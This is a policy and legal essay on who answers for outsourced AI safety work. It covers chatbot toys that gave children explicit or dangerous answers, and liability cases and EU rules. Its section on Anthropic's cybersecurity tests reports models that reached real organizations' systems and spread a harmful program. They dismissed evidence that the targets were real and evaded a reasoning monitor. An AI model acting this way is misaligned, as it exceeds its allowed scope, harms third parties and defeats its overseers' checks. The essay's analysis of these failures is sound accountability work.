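In the drug cases, someone did the outsourced work badly or dishonestly. Safety work in AI has also failed because a task lay between two companies and neither did it properly. In 2025 a consumer group found toymakers selling children's toys that ran on chatbots meant for adults. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, discovered that models had reached real companies' systems during tests in an outside firm's environment. Testing is a different service from filtering, but in both the buyer relies on work it does not see.

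### A teddy bear with a rented model

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, publishes a yearly report on dangerous toys. For the 2025 edition, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four toys that hold conversations through a language model. One could not keep an internet connection, so they fully tested three: Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket for ages 3 to 12 (unrelated to xAI's model of the same name); Miko 3, a small robot for ages 5 to 10; and Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy with no stated age range.

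The researchers asked about dangerous household objects and adult topics, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour.

| Toy | Objects it helped to find | Adult subjects, short exchange | Adult subjects, long conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curio's Grok | Plastic bags | Usually changed the subject | Kept to its limits |
| Miko 3 | Plastic bags, matches | Usually referred the user to a grown-up | Remembered too little for a long conversation to develop |
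| Kumma | Knives, pills, matches, plastic bags | Gave some information, then changed the subject | Gave explicit sexual answers and raised new sexual topics |

One conversation with the toy Kumma began with talk of a children's cartoon. When the researcher later mentioned a sexual term, the toy explained it and asked about the user's preferences. Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to ask such questions in the same way.

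Kumma used OpenAI's GPT-4o model by default. OpenAI had said in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. Long conversations also give a filter more chances to fail. If each answer had a 1% chance of being unsuitable, a conversation of 5 answers would have about a 5% chance of including an unsuitable one, and a conversation of 60 answers about a 45% chance (1 − 0.99^60). PIRG's tests cannot separate these two causes, and the researcher also pressed harder in the most explicit conversation. Whatever the cause, a deployer that tested its filter only on single messages would probably have missed most of what PIRG found.

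Common Sense Media (2026), a group that rates children's media, found that 27% of the answers from the AI toys it tested were unsuitable for children, including some about self-harm and drugs. That share depends on what the testers asked, so it does not show how often children would hear such answers while playing.

### Who was supposed to filter the bear's answers

FoloToy was the deployer and OpenAI the model provider. Murray and colleagues report that when PIRG asked OpenAI about companies that use its models in children's products, OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which require developers to "keep minors safe" and not to expose them to sexual or violent content. OpenAI also said that it gives developers some tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for breaches. PIRG could not tell whether toymakers had to use the tools, or whether they did. Cost was probably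 not an obstacle, since OpenAI's moderation service is free and covers sexual content.

Unlike some competitors, FoloToy did not claim on its website to have strong safeguards. It may have assumed that a well-known model came with enough of its own.

Kumma's design supports OpenAI's view that the developer, FoloToy, was responsible for safety filtering. The bear's owner could switch it to another company's model through a web page. When the researchers chose one from Mistral AI, the toy explained step by step how to light a match. OpenAI could not have filtered that answer, because it never passed through OpenAI's service. Only FoloToy could have applied one filter to every model the bear used.

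But OpenAI also told PIRG that nobody under 13 may use any of its models. So it had judged its models unsuitable for young children to use directly, and left toymakers to make them suitable without first checking that the toymakers could. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the PIRG reports, objected that AI companies were leaving child safety to "unvetted third parties."

### Signing up, and getting cut off

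After PIRG published its findings, OpenAI said it had blocked FoloToy's access, and FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its AI toys. Both companies answered for the failure in some way, but only after an outside group had found it, as with the chatbot Tessa.

In March 2026 PIRG tested how easily a new toymaker could get access to an AI model. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for no more than basic details such as an e-mail address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the testers would use its models and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes on each.

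Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use Google's models. OpenAI said that its policies apply to every developer, that it acts against those who break them, and that it runs classifiers to help prevent harm to minors. Those classifiers may have flagged some conversations with FoloToy's toy Kumma, but OpenAI announced action against FoloToy only after PIRG's report.

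The ban was also hard to verify. Landymore reports that FoloToy still claimed to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while OpenAI insisted that it had not restored access. FoloToy may have made a false claim or opened an account under another name. It could also have been running one of the models that OpenAI lets anyone download, which OpenAI cannot withdraw from a particular customer.

PIRG tested seven toys for its November 2026 report. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes two that gave sexually explicit answers and said where to find dangerous objects, with filters that weakened as conversations went on. One, the GoLabs AI Panda, listed ten places to look for knives. The other, Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, is for children as young as 3. Kumma, by contrast, now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones.

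PIRG criticized Alilo's toy bunny in a second round of tests in December 2025 (Harding, 2025, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*). Alilo promised a "rigorous and detailed review" and had a year to fix the toy, but PIRG judged its fix insufficient. FoloToy had lost its main model supplier and some sales, whereas Alilo's public response was the review. Two toys are too few to prove that cutting off access works, but the difference is what one would expect if toymakers respond more to losing business than to criticism.

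### A toy whose maker nobody could find

A rule that the deployer must answer for its product works only if someone can find the deployer. *AI teddy for three-year-olds gave unprompted self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) describes the BBC's November 2026 test of My Baby Bunny, a £75 talking toy for children as young as three. When the reporter asked what the word "sexual" meant, the toy seemed to mishear her. It replied as if she were suicidal and told her to call the emergency services.

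The BBC asked the website that sold the toy, people in the industry, and companies it thought might have made it, but could not identify the maker, so nobody was available to explain or correct the reply.

The mistake also shows a weakness that a test with typed messages would miss. A talking toy turns speech into text before a model or filter can check it, so if the speech software gets a word wrong, even a perfect text filter will check the wrong sentence. PIRG saw a milder case in 2025, when Miko 3 sometimes mistook its own name for the title of a violent video game and began talking about the game. The deployer, which may have bought the speech software from yet another company, would have to test the whole toy by speaking to it, preferably in children's voices.

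The shops that sell AI toys are easier to find than the companies that make them. *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that campaigners counted at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing. The government began investigating one of them, and Amazon started to remove it from sale after the newspaper's inquiries. When more than 155 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay that month to suspend sales of chatbot toys for under-16s, Amazon replied that it requires outside sellers to comply with the law. Daily Voice reports that many listings on Amazon's US site marketed the toys for three-year-olds but listed the age range as 16 to 18. Such a listing can attract the parents of toddlers while appearing to comply with the model provider's age limit.

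Regulators already stop other dangerous toys without relying on the maker's cooperation. US rules limit the lead in a child's toy to 100 parts per million, and Murray and colleagues count 498 shipments of toys that US officials cited for safety violations in the first half of 2025. Those checks cover what a toy is made of, but not what it will tell a child.

California policymakers have prepared broader restrictions that would pause sales of AI chatbot toys for under-16s from 1 January 2027, according to *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026) on the toy blog toynews-online.biz. If the pause binds shops as well as makers, it would stop sales of toys like My Baby Bunny. It would also stop sales of safer toys such as Curio's Grem, which directed sensitive questions to adults in the BBC's test.

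New EU toy safety rules require toy makers to assess the mental health risks of connected toys, Stan notes. In March 2026, two US senators asked the FTC to investigate whether Mattel and other toy companies were deceptively marketing unsuitable AI toys, according to Senator Tammy Duckworth's office (*Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children*, 2026). Neither approach helps much when nobody can identify the company.

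### Tests that reached real companies

Before releasing its models, Anthropic tests how well they can break into computer systems, partly to decide what safeguards they need. In a common exercise, called capture the flag, the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company's network. Irregular, an outside firm, built the environments for some of these exercises.

Anthropic turns off its usual safety filters for cybersecurity evaluations to measure what the model can do without them, so the tests are safe only if the environment has no connection to real systems. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that some of the environments did have one. Anthropic's prompts described a simulation without internet access, but internet access was available.

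After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs. It found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. In the most serious incident, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real records. In another, a model published a harmful program that ran on 15 outside computers. In the third, the model stopped when it recognized that its target was real. The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed anything.

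A fourth incident came to light in August, while Anthropic was gathering records for an outside review. It happened in January and involved an early version of an older model. Anthropic said in September that an automated search had missed this group of runs the first time. The company then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no other incidents as serious as the four already known. It did find those four again, which is some evidence that it could recognize such cases.

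#### The misunderstanding

The task was to make sure the environment was sealed. Irregular had built it, and Anthropic had written in the prompts that it was sealed. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and says neither firm knew about it until Anthropic's review. Anthropic has not explained which firm was supposed to block the connection or what each had told the other.

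Irregular has given much less detail than Anthropic about the failure the two companies shared. An Irregular spokesperson told Axios (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*) that the firm's own investigation was continuing and that it appreciated Anthropic's "collaboration and transparency."

Either company could have found the connection by checking it before the first test. Reading the records afterward was a much weaker safeguard, because Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of them. If a company reads a random 1% of 141,006 runs (a hypothetical share), it has about a 6% chance of including any of the six at issue (1 − 0.99^6). If it reads 10%, it will still miss all six more than half the time.

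In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had acted on a false statement in the prompt. In September, after learning more, it concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now thought the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and had pursued the task recklessly. When Anthropic reran parts of one model's test with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually kept going, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

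This affects how accountability is divided, because both firms contributed to the service with the open connection, while the reckless model was Anthropic's own product. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened in a sealed environment. The harm required both faults, and correcting either might have prevented it.

### The rules for outside testers

Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it started the review, and told Irregular and the affected organizations on 27 July. It acknowledged that many factors contributed, but said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone." Anthropic committed to fixing the problems, but did not say that it alone was at fault or promise to pay for the damage.

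A month later, Anthropic published rules for outside testers in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It asked every organization that tests unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to the rules, and said it was following them too. Each rule corresponds to something that had gone wrong.

| Rule | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| Run tests without internet access by default, and verify this before each evaluation | Neither firm knew about the open connection |
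| Confirm that the task can be solved | Models that could not reach their assigned target looked for others |
| State which systems are in and out of scope | The prompts set no limits on where to look |
| Monitor each run live, alert a person and end the run if it leaves its scope | Runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and nobody intervened |

The rules also change how testers should word a prompt. They should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access," because the instruction still applies if somebody has left a connection open. A model wrongly told that it has no access may treat any system it reaches as part of the exercise.

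Before a run, the tester should also have the model look for weaknesses in the environment, under close human supervision. For tests that need the internet, Anthropic will work with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its limits.

These rules leave much of the daily checking to the outside firm but keep Anthropic accountable for the result, as drug regulators do with a sponsor and its contractor. The published rules do not give Anthropic a right to inspect a tester's environment or records, although its contracts may. A tester could promise to verify the connection and then forget, and Anthropic might again learn about it months later.

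Monitoring can fail too. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors would reliably have caught the behavior, and that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three main incidents. But a second set of monitors, which check the models' written reasoning after the event, would have missed one of them because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A filter that relies on a model's explanation of its own conduct can therefore repeat the model's mistake.

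Anthropic also signed an agreement for METR, which evaluates AI models, to investigate independently. METR can see records from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information with it. The agreement was to run for eight weeks at first, with an option to extend. Anthropic chose its own reviewer, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did, but it has granted far more access than an auditor ordinarily gets. The access Anthropic describes covers its own records and staff. It is unclear whether METR can also question Irregular, the other party to the misunderstanding.

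### The supplier's answer and the buyer's answer

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have responded in opposite ways, but both held the buyer responsible. OpenAI was the supplier and said that toymakers had to protect children, which left it with little of the burden. Anthropic was the buyer, and it treated its vendor's failure as its own and had to make the repairs.

Anthropic was also much better able to carry out a buyer's duty. It had records of every run, staff who could search them, and control over a model that its testers needed. FoloToy rented a model from a far larger company and had no comparable view of how that company had trained it. My Baby Bunny's maker may not have an address. Making the buyer accountable is enough when the buyer is Anthropic, but if the buyer is an untraceable toymaker, the child's family can only hold the supplier and the shop accountable.

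In both cases, the company that supplied the model could enforce safety most effectively because it could refuse access. Anthropic used that power to set conditions for a small, high-risk group of outside testers, but not for customers who use its models with the safeguards on. A model provider could likewise require toymakers to declare that a product is for children, filter every answer, test long conversations, and name someone who will respond to complaints. PIRG found more than two dozen toys whose sellers claimed to use leading models, according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*. Even if there are ten times as many, a company that serves many thousands of developers could check them individually.

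Toymakers can evade such conditions by lying when they sign up or by using a downloaded model. A provider would have clear grounds to close an account opened with a false declaration, but it cannot cut off a downloaded model. For toys that use one, a regulator would have to act against the seller.

As a buyer, Anthropic imposed detailed conditions on the firms that test its models. It has also been a supplier, and in that role it was the only one of five companies to ask PIRG whether the product was for minors. But a question at sign-up cannot show how the finished toy will behave. Anthropic's prompt response to Irregular's environment is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond if a toy sold under another company's name failed.

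## Liability to the person harmed

A regulator can fine a company and a supplier can cut off a customer, but an injured user usually has to bring a claim to get medical bills paid. In the homework helper example, the software told a student how to mix two cleaners, and the gas injured the student. The filter had scored the answer 0.20 for danger, below the deployer's cut-off of 0.50, so the software showed it. The student's family could sue the deployer, the filter vendor, the model provider or all three.

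In common law countries such as the United States and Canada, where courts develop much of the law case by case, the most general ground for a claim is negligence. The family would have to show that the defendant owed the student a duty of care, did not take reasonable care, and so caused the injury. One missed answer does not prove carelessness, because a filter with a 5% miss rate lets through one harmful answer in twenty even when everyone has taken reasonable care. The family would need further evidence, for example that nobody had tested the filter on children's questions.

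### The claim against the deployer

The deployer is the easiest company to sue, because the person harmed knows its name and used its product. The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. It answered that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. According to another page on the site, the airline did not accept applications after the trip. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused the refund.

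The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

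Air Canada also weakened its case by producing little evidence. It relied on contract terms without supplying them, so that defense failed. It offered no figure for the reduced fare, and the tribunal inferred that any evidence it had would not have helped the airline. A tribunal could draw the same inference about a deployer that keeps no test results and no record of filter errors.

The ruling has limited weight. Business Law Today points out that it came from a tribunal, not a court. The case concerned a lost discount, not an injury, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the chatbot's type or who had built it.

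The homework company might therefore argue instead that it hired a reputable vendor and the vendor made the mistake. Under common law, a company is usually not liable for an independent contractor's carelessness if it chose the contractor with reasonable care. But a company with a non-delegable duty, such as an employer's duty to provide a safe workplace, is liable for the contractor's carelessness as if it were its own.

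It is an open question whether filtering answers for children is a non-delegable duty. A court might find that it is, because the company invites children to use the product and they cannot judge the filter for themselves. But courts keep the list of such duties short, because otherwise hiring a specialist would never protect a company from liability. The family may not need to show that the duty is non-delegable, since the company is also liable for its own carelessness, such as choosing a filter without asking for error rates, keeping a threshold meant for adults or ignoring complaints.

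### The claim against the filter vendor

The family has no contract with the vendor, so it is hard to show that the vendor owed the student a duty of care. A case over a large data breach at the hotel chain Marriott offers a helpful precedent. A US district judge found that Accenture, Marriott's IT services provider, had its own duty of care to Marriott's customers. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that Accenture's close and long-standing involvement in running the compromised security systems was a significant factor.

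Accenture resembles a filter vendor because its client hired it to protect other people. A vendor that tuned the filter for the homework company and monitored the results would be in much the same position. A vendor that offers every customer the same classifier on standard terms, and does not know that a given customer serves children, has a better argument that it owed the student nothing.

#### Vendors as agents

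Agency law is another possible ground for liability. An agent is a person or company that acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under its control. Agency usually matters because it makes the principal liable for what the agent does. Some statutes also make the agent itself liable, and *Mobley v. Workday* depends on statutes of this kind.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. US employment discrimination laws cover employers and "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley argued that the employers had made Workday their agent by giving it part of the hiring decision. Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) reports that in July 2024 the court dismissed his claim that Workday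 was an employment agency but let the agent claim continue.

Judge Rita Lin reasoned that Workday's software, as Mobley described it, took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. She contrasted it with a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out applicants over forty, where the employer makes the decision and the spreadsheet's maker only supplies a tool. In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claims go forward for applicants nationwide. Workday had said that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

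Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, generalizes the judge's distinction into a test of how much weight the vendor's output carries in the decision. Under this test, a vendor is an agent if its software rejects people on its own. The case is harder when the software gives a recruiter recommendations, because the vendor's status then depends on whether the recruiter really considers them or almost always follows them.

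On this test, a filter that blocks answers itself, as Microsoft's does, looks like an agent. A filter that returns only a score is harder to classify. No one at the homework company reads the score before the student sees the answer, so the score always determines whether the answer is shown. That suggests the filter is an agent, but the company wrote the rule that shows an answer scored 0.20, which suggests the filter is a tool. Chang would not treat the publisher of a downloadable model as an agent, because the publisher never agreed to act for the companies that run copies.

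The argument in Mobley depends on a statute that names agents. Even if the vendor is an agent, the student's family would need a comparable statute or would have to prove that the vendor itself was careless.

#### Where *Mobley* stands

No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Workday has challenged the age claims by citing a 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended the practice of judges deferring to federal regulators' interpretations of unclear statutes. Chang expects the same argument against the agent claims, but responds that they rely on the ordinary common law meaning of "agent" rather than a regulator's interpretation.

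In 2026, one ruling favored injured people and another favored the vendor, Workday. Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe both in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. In June, Judge Lin rejected Workday's argument that its liability under California law must depend on that of its customers. If the allegations are true, Workday is directly liable for its own part in the screening. In May, a magistrate judge let Workday withhold the results of its bias tests because its lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice.

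Maatman and colleagues, who write for employers, advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing for this reason. A filter vendor could do the same when it measures its miss rates. The student's family would then have to prove that the filter was bad without seeing the best evidence, unless they could afford to test the filter themselves.

### The claim against the model provider

The family could also claim that the homework helper was a defective product. Under strict liability, which many US states apply, the maker of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes even if the maker was careful. A company that supplied a defective part can be liable too. The filter vendor and the model provider could therefore be liable, since each supplied part of the chatbot.

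*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025) is the main test of the idea. Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer, aged 14, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app made by Character Technologies. She sued the company, its two founders and Google, where the founders had earlier worked on language models. In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims continue. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they would justify a remedy.

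Under the Florida rule the court applied, a supplier is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially helped build a sound component into the product and this made the product dangerous. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app's design and that the app needed Google's cloud computing service to run. The court found these allegations sufficient. It would not have been enough that Character Technologies used technology similar to what Google had published for everyone.

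The court also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted the wrongdoing. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help with it, and routine business services do not count as help. The court allowed the claim because Google's researchers had allegedly described the dangers and Google had allegedly tailored its services to this customer. A vendor that sells the same hosted filter to thousands of companies would probably avoid this liability because its services are routine.

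Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech and that an app is a service, not a product. The court was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at such an early stage. It treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The design faults Garcia alleged included the lack of age checks and of any way for users to exclude indecent content. The court therefore allowed a claim based partly on a missing filter, but that claim was against the company that made the app, not a filter vendor.

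These claims never went to trial. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants also settled four other cases. Google had always denied making the app or any part of it.

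#### Speech as a defense

A model provider in the student's case would probably raise the First Amendment defense that *Garcia* left unresolved. In Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023), Peter Henderson argues that the First Amendment probably protects much of what a model writes, partly because users have a right to receive it. Some companies might also claim immunity under Section 230, the US law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. Henderson notes that the more a company shapes its model's answers, the weaker its claim that the words came from someone else, so the law may reward companies that do less to make answers safe.

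Tran (2026) reports in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* that no company had seriously relied on Section 230 in a case about text written by AI. Tran suggests this is because a company that tried and lost might also lose the argument that its output is speech. Plaintiffs now allege defective design to avoid both the Section 230 and speech defenses. Eric Goldman, a law professor, worries in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that such suits could destroy the AI industry, though he thinks it equally possible that early wins like Garcia's are giving plaintiffs false hope.

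### No ruling on a failed filter

None of these three cases decides who must pay when a filter bought from another company misses something and a user gets hurt.

| Case | Nearest equivalent | Result so far | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | Deployer | Airline paid | Whether hiring an outside supplier would have been a defense |
| *Mobley* | Vendor whose software helps decide | Case continues | Liability where no statute names agents |
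| *Garcia* | Deployer and model provider | Settled | Whether the supplier's part was defective, and whether output is speech |

A vendor could also argue, as none of these defendants could, that its filter only failed to stop a dangerous answer that another company's model wrote. Common law courts are less willing to impose liability for failing to prevent harm than for causing it. The family would respond that the vendor took on the job of prevention, and that the deployer might otherwise have used a better filter.

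### The EU's new product liability rules

European law is about to become clearer on most of these points. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. A homework helper already on sale before that date stays under the old rules unless its maker changes it so much that it counts as a new product.

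The directive counts software as a product. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product or sells it under their own name, so the homework company would be a manufacturer even if it wrote none of the code. A component can be intangible, and can be a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. Both a hosted filter and the rented language model fit that description.

#### What counts as a defect

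A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including the needs of the intended users, so the standard is higher for a product aimed at children. When the "very purpose" of a product is to prevent damage, as with a safety filter, the court must take into account "any failure" to do so.

That is one of several circumstances. Read strictly, it would make every missed message evidence of a defect, and every filter misses some. Another circumstance is how the vendor presented the product. A vendor that published a 10% miss rate for English and no rate for Polish has told buyers what to expect, unlike one that advertised complete protection.

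The directive compensates people for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It would not have helped Moffatt, whose only loss was the price of a ticket. A defendant could also argue, as Character Technologies did in Florida, that words rather than software caused the harm.

#### Evidence and defenses

The manufacturer is liable without any proof of carelessness, but the student still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. The directive makes this easier in three ways:

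- Once the student has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If a company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that its product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury.
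- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the student needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

A company can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence, so the vendor's error rates, version history and complaint records would matter to both sides.

One especially useful defense for the filter vendor is that a component maker is not liable for a defect that comes from the finished product's design or its manufacturer's instructions. Suppose the answer about cleaners had scored 0.55, and the homework company had raised its cut-off from 0.50 to 0.80 to reduce complaints. The filter detected the danger, but the company's setting let the answer through. The defense would be weaker if the filter had timed out and passed the answer unchecked, as Microsoft's does by default, because the vendor chose that behavior.

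A vendor cannot avoid liability by showing that its filter was sound when first sold if the defect came from a later update, or the lack of one, while the software was still under its control. It has a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. That defense might cover a new way of bypassing filters, but not one that researchers had already published.

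#### Who pays, and who cannot opt out

If several companies are liable for the same injury, the student can claim the whole amount from any of them, and the companies then settle their shares among themselves. No contract can limit or exclude liability to the injured person, so a disclaimer in the filter vendor's terms, like those Rite Aid's facial recognition vendors used, would not affect the student's claim.

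The directive also helps when the maker is hard to find, as with the talking toy whose maker the BBC could not trace. If no manufacturer or importer in the EU can be identified, the injured person can ask the shop for a name. A shop that fails to give one within a month becomes liable itself, and an online marketplace can also become liable under certain conditions.

### Which countries have adopted it

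A directive does not by itself create claims between private parties. Each member state must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

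Germany passed its new product liability law in October, according to the governing coalition's press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Sweden will probably be a few weeks late. Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee backed a law with a proposed start date of 1 January 2027. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

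Because of the delay, a student in Vienna who is hurt by a chatbot launched on 10 December may have to rely on older Austrian rules, while a student in Berlin can use the new ones. The laws will also differ slightly. Reed Smith notes that Finland still does not excuse defects that science could not yet detect, and that the Finnish and Swedish proposals may make it easier for claimants to benefit from the presumptions.

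In 2022 the European Commission proposed a further law on fault-based claims over AI, which it withdrew in 2025. In October 2026 the Socialists and Greens in the European Parliament demanded its return, and the center-right answered that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The law would have mattered most to people whose losses the product rules don't cover.

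### Proposals in the United States

US proposals on liability are inconsistent. In its National Policy Framework for AI, published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress to set one national standard and override conflicting state laws. Tran explains that one recommendation would stop states from holding a developer responsible for someone else's use of its model to break the law. States could still enforce their laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety.

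This would move some liability from model providers to the companies and people who use their models. It might make little difference in the student's case, since asking about cleaners is not unlawful. It could matter a great deal for filters, because deployers buy them largely to stop other people's misuse. If the rule covered classifiers, it could excuse a vendor whose filter failed to stop that misuse.

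The framework has no legal force unless Congress acts on it, which Tran, writing in April, treated as a possibility. Lawmakers were still proposing new AI safeguards over the summer and early autumn, according to Law360's *Product Liability's Regulatory & Legislative Recap So Far*. If Congress did adopt the rule, Tran expects states to write narrower laws, because a company could challenge any broad safety duty as a disguised penalty for what users did.

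California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, is an example of a duty narrow enough to survive. It requires the operator (the deployer) to have procedures for users in crisis, make certain disclosures, and prevent sexually explicit content involving minors. An operator that buys a filter to meet these requirements still has to meet them if the filter fails. California's employment rules, by contrast, also cover vendors. Since October 2025 they have defined an employer's agent to include a company that carries out the employer's traditional functions through an automated system, which brings in vendors like Workday. Chang sees this as confirming Judge Lin's reasoning.

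### The deployer first, or everyone together

One view is that the injured person should sue the deployer, and the deployer should then recover what it can from its suppliers. The injured person then doesn't have to learn how a classifier works or find out which company made the mistake. The deployer already has the contracts and the logs, and making it pay gives it a reason to be careful in the choices it controls. The practical weakness is that the injured person gets nothing if the deployer has no money or can't be found.

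The EU addresses this through joint liability. Suppose the student's injuries cost €200,000, and a court considers the homework company 70% responsible and the filter vendor 30%. The student can collect all €200,000 from the vendor, which then has to recover €140,000 from the homework company. If the homework company cannot pay, the vendor bears that loss instead of the student. Joint liability also gives the vendor a reason to tell its customers about known faults, because it may have to pay for the harm that results if they aren't warned.

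The main objection to making vendors liable is that they may leave the market, because filters bring in little money compared with the damages for an injury. At 50 cents per thousand messages, about what Amazon's service charged, a vendor earns $500 for filtering a million messages. If 0.1% of those messages are harmful and the filter misses 10% of the harmful ones, it lets through 100. If one in every 100,000 missed messages leads to a successful claim of $500,000, the expected cost is $500 (100 ÷ 100,000 × $500,000), the vendor's entire revenue.

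This is less alarming than it looks for a paid filter, because the vendor could double its price and a homework company with 10,000 messages a day would pay $10 a day instead of $5. Chang similarly defends agent liability by pointing out that staffing agencies and recruiters have faced it for decades and are still in business, and that vendors can share the cost with customers by contract.

The objection is much stronger for free filters, because the vendor can't raise the price to cover claims. If OpenAI withdrew its free moderation service to avoid claims, some small deployers would switch to a paid one, but others would run without any filter, and their miss rate would go from perhaps 10% to 100%. Liability for misses could also make the remaining filters too strict. A child injured by a wrong answer can sue, but the thousands of users who get a needless refusal almost never can, so a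 vendor worried about lawsuits would lower its thresholds for blocking.

The directive deals with part of this problem by exempting free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a hate speech classifier is exempt, but a company that builds it into a paid chatbot is liable for the result. The exemption may not cover Mistral AI, NVIDIA or OpenAI when they publish filters that anyone can download, because under the directive supply can be commercial even when the product is free. A small software company can also agree with its customer in advance that the customer won't seek repayment from it, though the injured person can still sue either of them.

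Control over the filter would be a fair basis for dividing liability. A vendor that hosts the filter can measure it, update it and see when it fails, so it can reduce the harm and should share liability to the person injured. A company that only publishes a classifier cannot do any of that once others have downloaded it. It should be liable for false statements about how well the classifier works, and the deployer that used it in a service for children should bear the remaining liability.

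## Who bears the loss between deployer and vendor

After the homework company pays the injured student's family, it will try to recover some of the money from the filter vendor. That claim depends mostly on what the two companies agreed, which doesn't affect the family's rights.

Four kinds of contract clause determine how much the deployer gets back from the vendor. A warranty is a promise about the product, such as a miss rate below 10% on English messages. A disclaimer states that the vendor makes no such promise. A liability cap sets the most one company can recover from the other, whatever it has lost. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other company's losses when an outsider, such as the student's family, makes a claim.

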